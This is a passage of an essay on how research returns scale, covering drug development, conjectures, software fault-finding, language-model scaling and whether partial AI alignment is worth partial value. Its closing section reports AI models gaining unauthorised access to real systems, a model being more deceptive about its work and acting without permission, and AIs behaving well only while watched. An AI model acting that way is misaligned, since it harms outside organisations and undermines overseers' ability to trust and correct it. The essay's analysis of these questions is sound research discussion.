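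Then the trend broke, and yearly approvals roughly doubled. On a logarithmic curve, this would require total effort to start growing about twice as fast. Scannell instead credits modern genetics, which made it easier to match the mechanism of a disease to the patients who have it, especially for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. New knowledge had made some problems easier, so the industry was no longer on the same curve. The new drugs also had fewer eligible patients each. If approvals double while the average number of eligible patients per drug halves, the number of people who could benefit stays the same.

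The long decline may also come from competition with older drugs rather than from running out of easy ideas. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as before, so the next drug for that disease must compete with a good, cheap one. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. Scannell argues that this pushes companies towards conditions such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, for which laboratory models poorly predict what will help patients. Within a single disease, then, drugs behave partly like an any-one bundle, because one good treatment removes much of the value of finding another.

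In *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, Pauly and Myers (2016) also thought the industry was healthier than approvals per dollar suggested. They borrowed an argument from the economist David Ricardo, who observed that when demand for grain rises, farmers bring poorer land into use, so the average acre yields less even though nobody is farming worse. Similarly, a larger or richer population makes it profitable to develop drugs that once looked too expensive.

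Pauly and Myers compared spending and approvals across classes of drugs, using data from the industry's trade association. They found that fixed costs had risen since the late 1980s but that the marginal productivity of investment had not fallen.

Pauly and Myers found a steady response of drug approvals to recent spending, combined with conditions that worsened over time. They interpreted the worsening as fixed costs, but their findings can also fit logarithmic returns, where the curve relates total results to total effort. On that curve, a year's output is about kR/z, where R is the year's spending and z is the total so far. Doubling R doubles the year's output, as it would with linear returns. Returns diminish only because z keeps growing, and if it grows at a similar rate in every class of drugs, the decline will appear in a statistical model as a general worsening over time.

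Their later figures are also less direct, because they had firms' spending by class of drug only up to about 2000 and predicted it for later years from demand and earlier public research. The predictions were often lower than the industry's actual spending.

### Is medical research really growing?

A more basic objection is that research effort may not have grown. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, used language models to pick out reports of clinical trials from about 35 million records of medical publications. They found about 150,000 reports from 2010 to 2022, with false positive and false negative rates below 5%. The number per year and several measures of the trials' quality hardly changed. Bloom and his co-authors had found that the number rose, which Durvasula's team attribute to a keyword search that also counted articles merely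 discussing trials, such as literature reviews. The number of other medical papers nearly doubled, largely because of publications from China, but their average quality fell.

If effort is constant from year to year and health improves at a constant pace, total returns are linear. With logarithmic returns, the yearly improvement would shrink.

A count of trials leaves out their cost. The same number of trials could require much more money if each became larger or more expensive, and someone deciding whether to give another million dollars needs to know what it would buy. Durvasula and colleagues rejected spending figures because drug companies report their own spending and outsiders cannot check it. Their data also begin in 2010, just when the long fall in approvals per dollar ended, so we can learn little from them about the sixty years before.

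None of these studies of drugs and trials measures how much health the research produced. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) presents a rough attempt by Cotton-Barratt to measure this. He estimated that medical research used the equivalent of $600 billion a year and that each year's progress added about 2 million quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to a year in full health. Extra research today also brings later discoveries forward. With logarithmic returns, that benefit shrinks at the same rate as funding grows, which he put at 3% a year, so the total is 33 times the first year's benefit. He arrived at a cost of about $8,500 per QALY, with a range of $2,000 to $36,000.

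The logarithmic curve is a fairly important assumption here. If η were 0.5, the benefit would fade at 1.5% a year and effectively last twice as long, so each QALY would cost half as much.

### Conjectures and proofs

Mathematics has unusually clear thresholds, since a conjecture is open until someone proves or refutes it. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures take to be proved. They could not reject the simplest pattern, in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being proved in any year, so the average time to proof is about a century.

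This is consistent with the Pareto version of the threshold model, in which the next unit of effort after z units has a probability α/z of succeeding. If the total effort on a conjecture grows at a rate g, its chance of being settled in a given year is constant at αg. With g at 2%, a yearly chance of 1% implies that α is 0.5, so each doubling of effort would settle about 29% of the conjectures still open.

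However, the yearly chance would also be constant if every conjecture got the same attention each year and success were a matter of luck. Hisano and Sornette concluded that growth in the number of mathematicians largely hides the true distribution, and that their list of conjectures was too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

Artificial intelligence makes the effort even harder to measure. Suppose mathematicians have spent 10,000 person-years on a conjecture, and one of them then proves it in a single further year with an AI model's help. At a 10% chance of success per doubling of effort, that last year had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of success. The proof is less surprising under the model if the AI's work also counts as effort, because the total may then be several times larger. But there is no settled way to convert an AI's work into person-years, and someone who chooses the conversion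 rate after seeing which problems were solved can make almost any curve fit.

Person-years can also measure the wrong activity. If an AI model supplies the main ideas of a proof and people only verify and simplify it, a funder can learn something from their hours about how much work it takes to check a result, but very little about how hard it is to find.

A new tool can also make many problems easier at once. Researchers then solve them at around the same time, and the field's total jumps, as it does for a bundle whose parts share most of their difficulty.

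Other mathematical work has a more graded record. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Mathematicians search for curves of higher rank. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29, beating the rank of at least 28 that Elkies had reached in 2006. Unlike an unfinished proof, each new record is a complete result even if no one goes further.

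The value curve g(u) does not fit this search very well, though, because it requires a point at which the problem is finished, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If they don't, the search has no D, and a rank of 29 does not correspond to any share of the total progress. Whether the work has graded or all-or-nothing value can also depend on its purpose. For someone who mainly wants to know whether a limit exists, the new records don't answer the question, since no finite list of examples can prove that ranks go on rising forever.

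A conjecture can also be proved in useful parts. In 2025, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. The value of their result does not depend on a proof for higher dimensions.

### When a few discoveries carry most of the value

Counting drugs or theorems gives every success equal weight, which makes a field's progress look smoother than it is. In a count of drug approvals, the mRNA vaccines against COVID matter no more than any other new drug, though Scannell points out that they let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs bring only marginal gains.

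In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber (1998) explored what happens if the benefits of discoveries follow a power law, where the chance that a discovery is worth more than W is proportional to 1/W^μ. A smaller μ means that more of the value lies in rare, enormous successes. Companies keep poor records of what their research achieves, so they studied the film industry instead, which also combines talent, investment and luck. In 1993, *Jurassic Park* earned more than $868 million in cinemas, almost forty times as much as the hundredth most successful film. The best fit for that year's films was a μ of about 1.3, and the estimate from 1977 to 1994 data was about 1.5.

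Film revenues are weak evidence about science, but the arithmetic is useful for any field with benefits of this kind. With ordinary variation, a total that includes four times as many discoveries is half as uneven relative to its size. Halving the unevenness takes eight times as many discoveries if μ is 1.5, and about twenty times as many if μ is 1.3. If μ is below 1, the total never becomes smooth, because the largest discovery still accounts for a sizeable share of it however many others there are.

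In one simulation, a country spends 1% of its income on research, and research makes the economy grow by about 1% a year on average. But in most years the research loses a little money, and then a lucky discovery pays for many years at once. Another simulation runs for ten thousand years and still contains long stretches in which research appears to be a waste. Someone estimating the returns from a few decades of data could get almost any answer, depending on whether those decades included a big success.

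Sornette and Zajdenweber assumed a relation between funding and average benefit. In the main version of their model, average benefit is proportional to funding, and in another version returns diminish, but the bursts occur in both. A field can therefore have linear expected returns and a very jagged curve of realised returns.

Cotton-Barratt's law for whole fields assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. For fields where one may be, Cotton-Barratt suggests in *Areas of endeavour* going back to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, or perhaps using a hybrid. A hybrid seems right for a field such as pandemic vaccines, where the many small results could follow the bundle curve and the rare large one would have its own chance of success.

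### Why growth over time cannot settle the shape

The fields with the longest records mostly show flat or slowly changing output despite rapidly growing effort. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so would linear returns if each result required steadily more effort for reasons unrelated to how much had already been discovered. For example, regulators might demand larger drug trials every year.

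Results may also drive spending. Decoding Bio's *a conversation with jack scannell* describes the drug industry's habit of responding to problems by adding money and people, because past returns had been good and a large budget signalled status. In that case, spending could have grown at 8% a year regardless of marginal returns.

These explanations fit the same history but have different implications for funding. Suppose a field's total effort has grown at 4% a year and its yearly output has been flat. The table shows yearly output, as a multiple of the old level, after a funder permanently doubles yearly spending relative to the old trend or freezes it at today's amount. "Rising costs" means that returns are linear but each result costs 4% more every year.

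| Years after the change | Doubled, logarithmic returns | Doubled, rising costs | Frozen, logarithmic returns | Frozen, rising costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

If returns are logarithmic, most of the gain in yearly output from doubling the budget disappears within 25 years, whereas the whole gain lasts if rising costs are the explanation. The difference is hard to see early on, especially after a freeze, when the two explanations give almost the same output for a decade. Telling them apart from a field's history would require a large and lasting change in funding, and output regular enough to measure.

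Comparing institutions in the same year avoids the problem of trends. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews studies of this kind. Two comparisons of countries found increasing returns to scale. A study of British universities found constant returns, and a study of Dutch ones found varying returns. But a large university and a small one start from the same body of published science, so in the expression kR/z they have different R but the same z. Twice the budget should therefore produce about twice the output, even if returns to the field's total effort are logarithmic.

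A better comparison would follow fields whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to their scientific prospects. Pauly and Myers tried something similar, using population changes to predict the market for each class of drugs. An ageing population makes heart drugs more profitable, and so attracts more research, without making them easier to discover. Such a study would have to follow the extra effort for decades to reveal a logarithmic curve, until the total effort had noticeably increased.

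## Measured systems made of many parts

Nobody can list all the open questions in a research field or measure how much effort each one will take. People who test software or train neural networks can count many of the parts of their systems and measure effort in program runs or computing power. But neither kind of effort is much like research. Random testing, for example, requires no insight or choice of target, and it will find any fault if it goes on for long enough. Researchers can therefore use these systems to test the arithmetic of adding up many all-or-nothing parts, but not to learn how hard open problems are.

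### Why failures fall off as one over testing time

A fault is a mistake in a program that makes it fail on some inputs. Suppose testers try random inputs and correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 takes 1,000 tests to find on average, so its difficulty D is about 1,000. The chance that it is still hidden after t tests is e^(−t/D).

If all the faults are equally difficult, the program improves very quickly. With 100 faults of difficulty 1,000, it fails on about 3.7% of inputs after 1,000 tests, but on only about one in 220,000 after 10,000 tests.

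Real programs usually improve much more slowly. In 1984 Musa and Okumoto published *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, which assumes that each correction lowers the failure rate by the same percentage on average. If the rate starts at λ₀ and each correction multiplies it by e^(−θ), the results, as given by Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, are

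failures found by time t = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

failure rate at time t = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt)

The first formula has the same form as the easiest-first curve for an additive bundle, with 1/θ in place of c and λ₀ in place of 1/x. Random inputs usually reveal the easiest faults first, even though testers don't choose them, because those faults affect the most inputs. One test also checks for all the remaining faults at once, whereas researchers have to spend effort on each problem separately. This difference stretches the curve horizontally but doesn't change the marginal return in the middle of the range.

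Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, worked out which mixture of faults produces exactly this curve. The difficulties have to be log-uniform, with a gradual cutoff at the easy end. To see why, note that a fault of difficulty D adds (1/D)e^(−t/D) to the failure rate after t tests. If there are c faults for each unit of the logarithmic scale, then over a wide range

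failure rate after t tests = c ∫ (1/D) e^(−t/D) dD/D = c/t

After t tests, testers have found almost all the faults with difficulties far below t, and the faults with difficulties far above t hardly ever cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from faults with difficulties near t. After ten times as many tests, there are just as many faults near the new t, but each causes failures a tenth as often.

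This is close to the slowest improvement possible. (1/D)e^(−t/D) is at most 1/(et) for any D, so N faults can never produce a failure rate above N/(et). If the faults are all equally difficult, the failure rate reaches that limit once and then drops far below it, but with a wide spread of difficulties it stays within a constant factor of the limit for a long time. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball derived a similar limit with methods from thermodynamics and concluded that a program that must run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more.

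The logarithmic curve never levels off, but a real program has a finite number of faults. According to lecture notes from Colorado State University (2020), the model predicts well, and this mismatch is unimportant in practice because testing almost always stops well before the faults run out.

### Debugging the same program fifty times

An ordinary program is debugged only once, which shows very little about how often each fault would have caused trouble. Two studies for NASA solved this by putting the faults back and debugging the programs again. In the first, *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982), two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) added six more programs. The tasks included satellite calculations and a missile-tracking simulation.

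The researchers fed random inputs to each program and compared its output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. They corrected each fault as it appeared, then restored the original program and repeated the process with new inputs, 50 times in all. The table gives the averages for one of the satellite programs, written by a programmer with more than 20 years' experience.

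| Faults found | Further tests needed for this fault | Total tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | 35 | 64 |
| 5 | 100 | 164 |
| 6 | 460 | 624 |
| 7 | 911 | 1,535 |
| 8 | 3,061 | 4,596 |

Going from two faults to five took 46 times as many tests, and going from five to eight took another 28 times as many. That is about 0.54 faults per doubling of tests in the first interval and 0.62 in the second, which is very close to logarithmic returns.

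The spread of difficulties explains this. The researchers found 15 different faults in this program over the 50 repetitions. The most common caused a failure in almost half of all tests, and the rarest in about four tests per million. Tenfold bands of failure rate, starting with the most common faults, contain 2, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4 faults. This is about as even as one could expect from 15 faults, but three of them appeared in only one repetition each, so their rates are very uncertain.

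In most of the other programs, the logarithm of the failure rate also fell in a roughly straight line as the number of corrections rose. Nagel and colleagues were surprised by how little the slope varied between programmers and programming languages. A programmer's experience mostly affected how reliable the program was at the start. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking software, also found an approximately log-linear pattern and faults that differed greatly in how often they caused failures.

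Two programs had no curve to measure because each had only one known fault, and more than 20,000 further tests of each program found no others. Both were written for a fourth problem, which turned out to be too easy for experienced programmers.

Nagel and colleagues also retested two of the earlier programs with a different mixture of inputs. One fault became about six times rarer, but the overall pattern of improvement remained. How hard a fault is to find therefore depends partly on how people look for it. Brady and colleagues observed something similar in commercial software, where a team's progress slows down and then a new tester, who tries different things, quickly finds several important faults.

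### Counting faults or counting failures

Ed Adams studied failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products over several years. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarised the data by sorting faults by the average time a user would wait for each one to cause a failure.

| Average years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures users would meet |
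|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The nine products were remarkably alike. The rarest class, for example, contained between 31% and 34% of the faults in every one of them.

The difficulties vary by a factor of more than 3,000, but they are not log-uniform. Each class is about 3.2 times as difficult as the next, so a log-uniform distribution would put 12.5% of the faults in each, but difficult faults greatly outnumber easy ones. Brady and colleagues noted that the distribution approaches log-uniform only among the rarer faults.

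This makes the number of faults found grow faster than a logarithm. If the faults in the table were the only ones, 10 years of combined use by all customers would reveal about 5% of them, 100 years would reveal 19%, and 1,000 years would reveal 55%. (A thousand customers accumulate 1,000 years of use in one year.) The second tenfold increase in use adds more than twice as many faults as the first, and over the whole range the number found grows roughly with the square root of use.

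Users, however, care more about failures than faults, and correcting a fault that appears every 5,000 years hardly helps them. Measured by the share of failures prevented, the same corrections achieve 62% of the possible benefit after 10 years, 88% after 100 and 98% after 1,000. By this measure, returns diminish much faster than logarithmically, because the easiest faults to find are also the most valuable to fix. Cotton-Barratt's law for whole fields assumes that difficulty and value are unrelated, but in software they are closely related by definition.

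Adams's data also violate the assumption that the list of faults only gets shorter. According to Cobb and Mills, he traced most of the failures to earlier attempts to fix other failures. The data can't include faults that no customer had yet encountered, so very difficult faults are probably even more common than the table suggests.

### Skills that a neural network has or lacks

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The average error of these predictions is called the loss. As developers add computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the loss falls along a smooth curve, although much of what the models can learn about language seems to come in separate pieces.

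Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth curve of this kind is the sum of many small steps. In their model, knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and a network either has a particular skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and each missing skill adds the same error whenever it is needed. After the network has learned n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to

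1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(αn^α)

This is a power law, the shape researchers observe in real networks. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. They then used a language model's gradients, the signals that adjust it during training, to sort its behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires.

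The model is an additive bundle, but it differs from Cotton-Barratt's field of equally valuable problems. If a network's size limits how many skills it can learn, each skill takes up about the same capacity, but some are worth far more than others. The marginal return falls as 1/n^(1+α), so total returns are close to logarithmic only when α is small. With an α of 0.1, each doubling of n removes about 7% of the remaining avoidable loss, so the tenth doubling removes a little over half as much as the first.

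When data is the limit, skills also differ in how much text they take to learn, because a network must train on more text to encounter a rare skill often enough. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this idea to networks trained on the same text several times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much different text is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a network design that can solve more of certain artificial tasks might also improve faster on ordinary text. Both papers assume that skills are discrete, so they are better evidence that the idea is useful than that it is true.

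Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split the overall loss into separate curves for groups of examples on which the network improved in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, they found sudden improvements that the average had hidden, and many of the groups corresponded to recognisable abilities.

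It is much more doubtful that the skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization model usually treats skills as separate, additive contributions and leaves out how they build on one another. It also notes that the skills found by automatic sorting often aren't ones a person would recognise as skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

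The order of learning also affects the predicted returns. In the quantization model, a network works on all its skills in parallel, and rarer skills take longer. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which the network learns skills one after another and each takes about the same time. The quantization model predicts that loss falls more slowly with training time than with network size, while the Domino model predicts the same rate for both. According to the paper, the Domino model is closer to published results, but neither model fully describes them. As with EdgeBench, the smooth total cannot show whether the parts are independent.

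### How scoring can create a jump

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" in 2022 for tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps in performance came from the choice of score.

When a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the steps of the answer form an all-required bundle. Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps, and errors in different steps are independent. Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% then raises the share of perfect answers from 12% to 82%. The next table is based on the assumption that each doubling of computing power halves the error rate per step.

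| Computing power | Steps correct | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 12% |
| 8 | 95% | 36% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 32 | 98.75% | 78% |

For the same models, the share of correct steps rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

I don't think this always makes the jump an illusion. If someone will use a calculation without checking it, a perfect answer may be worth a lot and an answer with one wrong step may be worth nothing. The benefit then really does jump, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. If a person can easily correct one bad step, counting correct steps is a better measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps only under a binary score. As with chip density, the better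 score for measuring returns is the one that tracks the benefit.

Other researchers found jumps that remain when models are scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large collections of multiple-choice questions to test copies of models saved during training. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities they gave to all the answers. The last two can change gradually, but all three began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary.

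Chance may explain another part of the dispute. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices in training. On a test of adding numbers longer than those in the training data, the networks fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on each answer's worst token.

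The average over many such networks can rise smoothly with size, like the expected curve for an all-or-nothing problem. A developer who trains only one network of each size might see a sudden jump, no change, or even a decline.

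## Argument about AI: is partial alignment worth part of the value?

A language model's progress can look gradual or sudden depending on whether a test gives credit for partly correct answers. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people want, raises a similar issue with much more at stake. This work may be only partly finished when someone builds a system far more capable than any human. People disagree about whether they would then get part of the benefit or none of it, so they disagree about the shape of the value curve g.

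Alignment makes today's systems more useful and less harmful, and it makes much more capable future systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. People often confuse these two benefits. The first is clearly graded. A coding assistant that oversteps its instructions once in a thousand tasks is worth more than one that does so once in ten, although neither is perfect. The dispute is mainly about whether the second benefit is graded too.

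Suppose avoiding catastrophe makes up 99% of the total value, and half the work brings half of the present benefit but no protection from catastrophe. Then g(1/2) is 0.005. Someone who judged only by how well today's systems behave would put it at 0.5, a hundred times too high.

### Why "mostly aligned" might not be enough

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no, but add that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic. They accept that developers who knew what they were doing could, in principle, build an AI with some tolerance for error. That tolerance lowers the difficulty D, because people can stop short of perfection, but the value curve is still all-or-nothing because work that falls short of the new D has no value.

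Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that success with weak systems may not carry over to powerful ones. Researchers can learn a lot from AIs too weak to be dangerous, but the first AIs powerful enough to put humanity past a point of no return would differ in many critical ways. Researchers would have to allow for all the differences in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature field, and wildly unrealistic while developers don't understand the systems they train.

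They don't rely on a sudden leap in ability. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but they say their argument works without this assumption. The catastrophe in their book comes from AIs not far beyond human level.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time would give people 95% of a good future. One reason to agree is that small chances of disaster compound over many decisions, as mistakes do over the tasks in Kremer's O-ring model. But most mistakes are not disasters, and people can often undo them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned that an AI can behave well today for reasons that will stop applying. For example, a system that behaves well because people would catch it misbehaving might have a perfect record until it could avoid detection.

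Yudkowsky argued earlier that human value is fragile, so that leaving out one part could make the future almost worthless. A powerful AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. If it lacked only a concern for consciousness, it might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoys. On this view, human values are like an all-required bundle.

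Critics reply that these examples omit a whole ingredient, a mistake people make when they write lists. Someone describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a system that has learned from many pictures will usually produce something that looks like a face. An AI that learns values from examples may likewise get them slightly wrong without missing any of them entirely. This reply is weaker for an AI that only pretends to share its developers' values, because training no longer pushes its real aims towards the intended ones, so they could be completely different.

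### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of omitted goals. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot can eventually increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot pursues this fixed objective as far as it can.

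One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A robot told to maximise revenue and engagement will take resources from the other two. If it does so evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at zero.

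The robot ends up doing harm, but it doesn't destroy all the value. In this example, a robot whose objective includes J of the four attributes achieves √(J/4) of the best possible total, which is 50% for one attribute, 71% for two and 87% for three. If utility were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, leaving out any one would reduce it to zero. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on how its parts combine, as well as on whether any are missing.

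The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute will eventually push utility below any level, however low. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, changing the world too much in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.

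The theorem also assumes that reducing an attribute always frees resources. In the recommendation example this is false below zero, because negative amounts have positive squares and so use up resources, and the loss stops growing once the attribute reaches zero. For a case without this limit, suppose two attributes, s₁ and s₂, share a fixed budget, utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), and both attributes start at zero, so utility starts at −2. If the robot's objective includes only s₁, utility falls to −3.1 when s₂ can drop by 1 unit, to −148 when it can drop by 5, and to about −22,000 when it can drop by 10.

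The outlook is much better if people can keep changing the objective and the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. People can then name the attributes that matter most at the moment, and update the list before the robot starts to do harm. Each step is guaranteed to improve the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the objective doesn't help against a robot that wastes resources without limit, since the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

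If the robot also leaves every attribute the objective omits unchanged, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. Two rounds are enough in the recommendation example. The robot first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and then does the same with well-being and engagement. The total reaches 20, although the objective never includes more than two attributes at a time. With a single fixed objective that included two attributes, the total ended at 14.1.

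These conditions are demanding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and that the robot must not hinder people from changing its objective. Their model can therefore support either side, because an incomplete objective is a fairly minor problem while people can keep correcting it but can be ruinous if they lose that ability.

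### The case for correcting as we go

The case for graded value has strengthened as AI has developed in small steps. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

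Part of the reason for optimism is that language models learn from human writing. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values, since many systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Garriga-Alonso now thinks models understand these values "fairly innately" after training on human text. A model that understands a value may still not act on it, but developers can tell it to be harmless without first having to define harm.

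The other part is that developers can fail and try again. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Researchers also create misaligned models to test which remedies work, and use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

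For this to work, developers have to notice faults and correct them fast enough to keep up with the growing influence of AI. Suppose that harm is proportional to the number of uncorrected faults multiplied by the influence of the systems that have them, and that influence doubles every year. If developers remove 60% of the remaining faults each year, harm falls by 20% a year, to about a tenth of its initial level after ten years. If they remove only a third each year, harm grows about 18-fold in that time.

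Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes failures that people survived and could learn from. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. However, Anthropic's first search had missed some relevant transcripts, so it didn't identify an incident from January until August or later. Developers can't correct a fault during such a delay, and a more capable system could do much more harm in the same time.

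Several people in Transformer's article doubt that these successes will continue. Leike himself says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that basic oversight methods worked better than he had expected, but he expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems as AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it does. These are reasons to think g could be graded for weak systems and close to a step for strong ones.

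Lower estimates of risk don't show the shape of the curve either. Dalrymple could believe that alignment is graded and mostly done, or that it has a threshold that people have probably already passed. Greenblatt says that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will and serious investment could reduce it to 7%. This also fits both curves, because if nobody knows D, expected risk falls smoothly with effort even when there is a threshold.

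On Dalrymple's new estimate, further alignment work can remove at most 5–8 percentage points of extinction risk, about a seventh of the most it could remove under his old estimate. The shape of g also matters more to someone who thinks the work is nearly finished, because near the top of the range of possible difficulties, another unit of effort is worth much more if the benefit is all-or-nothing than if it is graded.

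### Pass marks for graded scores

Even if safety is graded, institutions often have to make yes-or-no decisions about it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on two aspects of alignment. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

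Deception and overstepping are matters of degree, but the decision to release was all-or-nothing. A company might score alignment out of 100 and release a model only if it scores at least 80. Raising the score from 60 to 79 would then bring no revenue from that model. Going from 79 to 80 would bring all of it, even though the risk to users might hardly change. A history of releases and cancellations would therefore fit a threshold model even if harm fell smoothly as the score rose.

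When a model must pass several tests, the tests form an all-required bundle, so excellent results on most can't make up for failing one. A cancelled model can still have some value. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and what it learned from the cancelled one may help.

A developer that knows the pass mark and its current score can estimate how much work remains, but the pass mark can change. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds and paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for GPT-6 Astra. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, once it met new requirements. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment test that can block a model from internal use, so a model can be held to a pass mark well before its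 public release.

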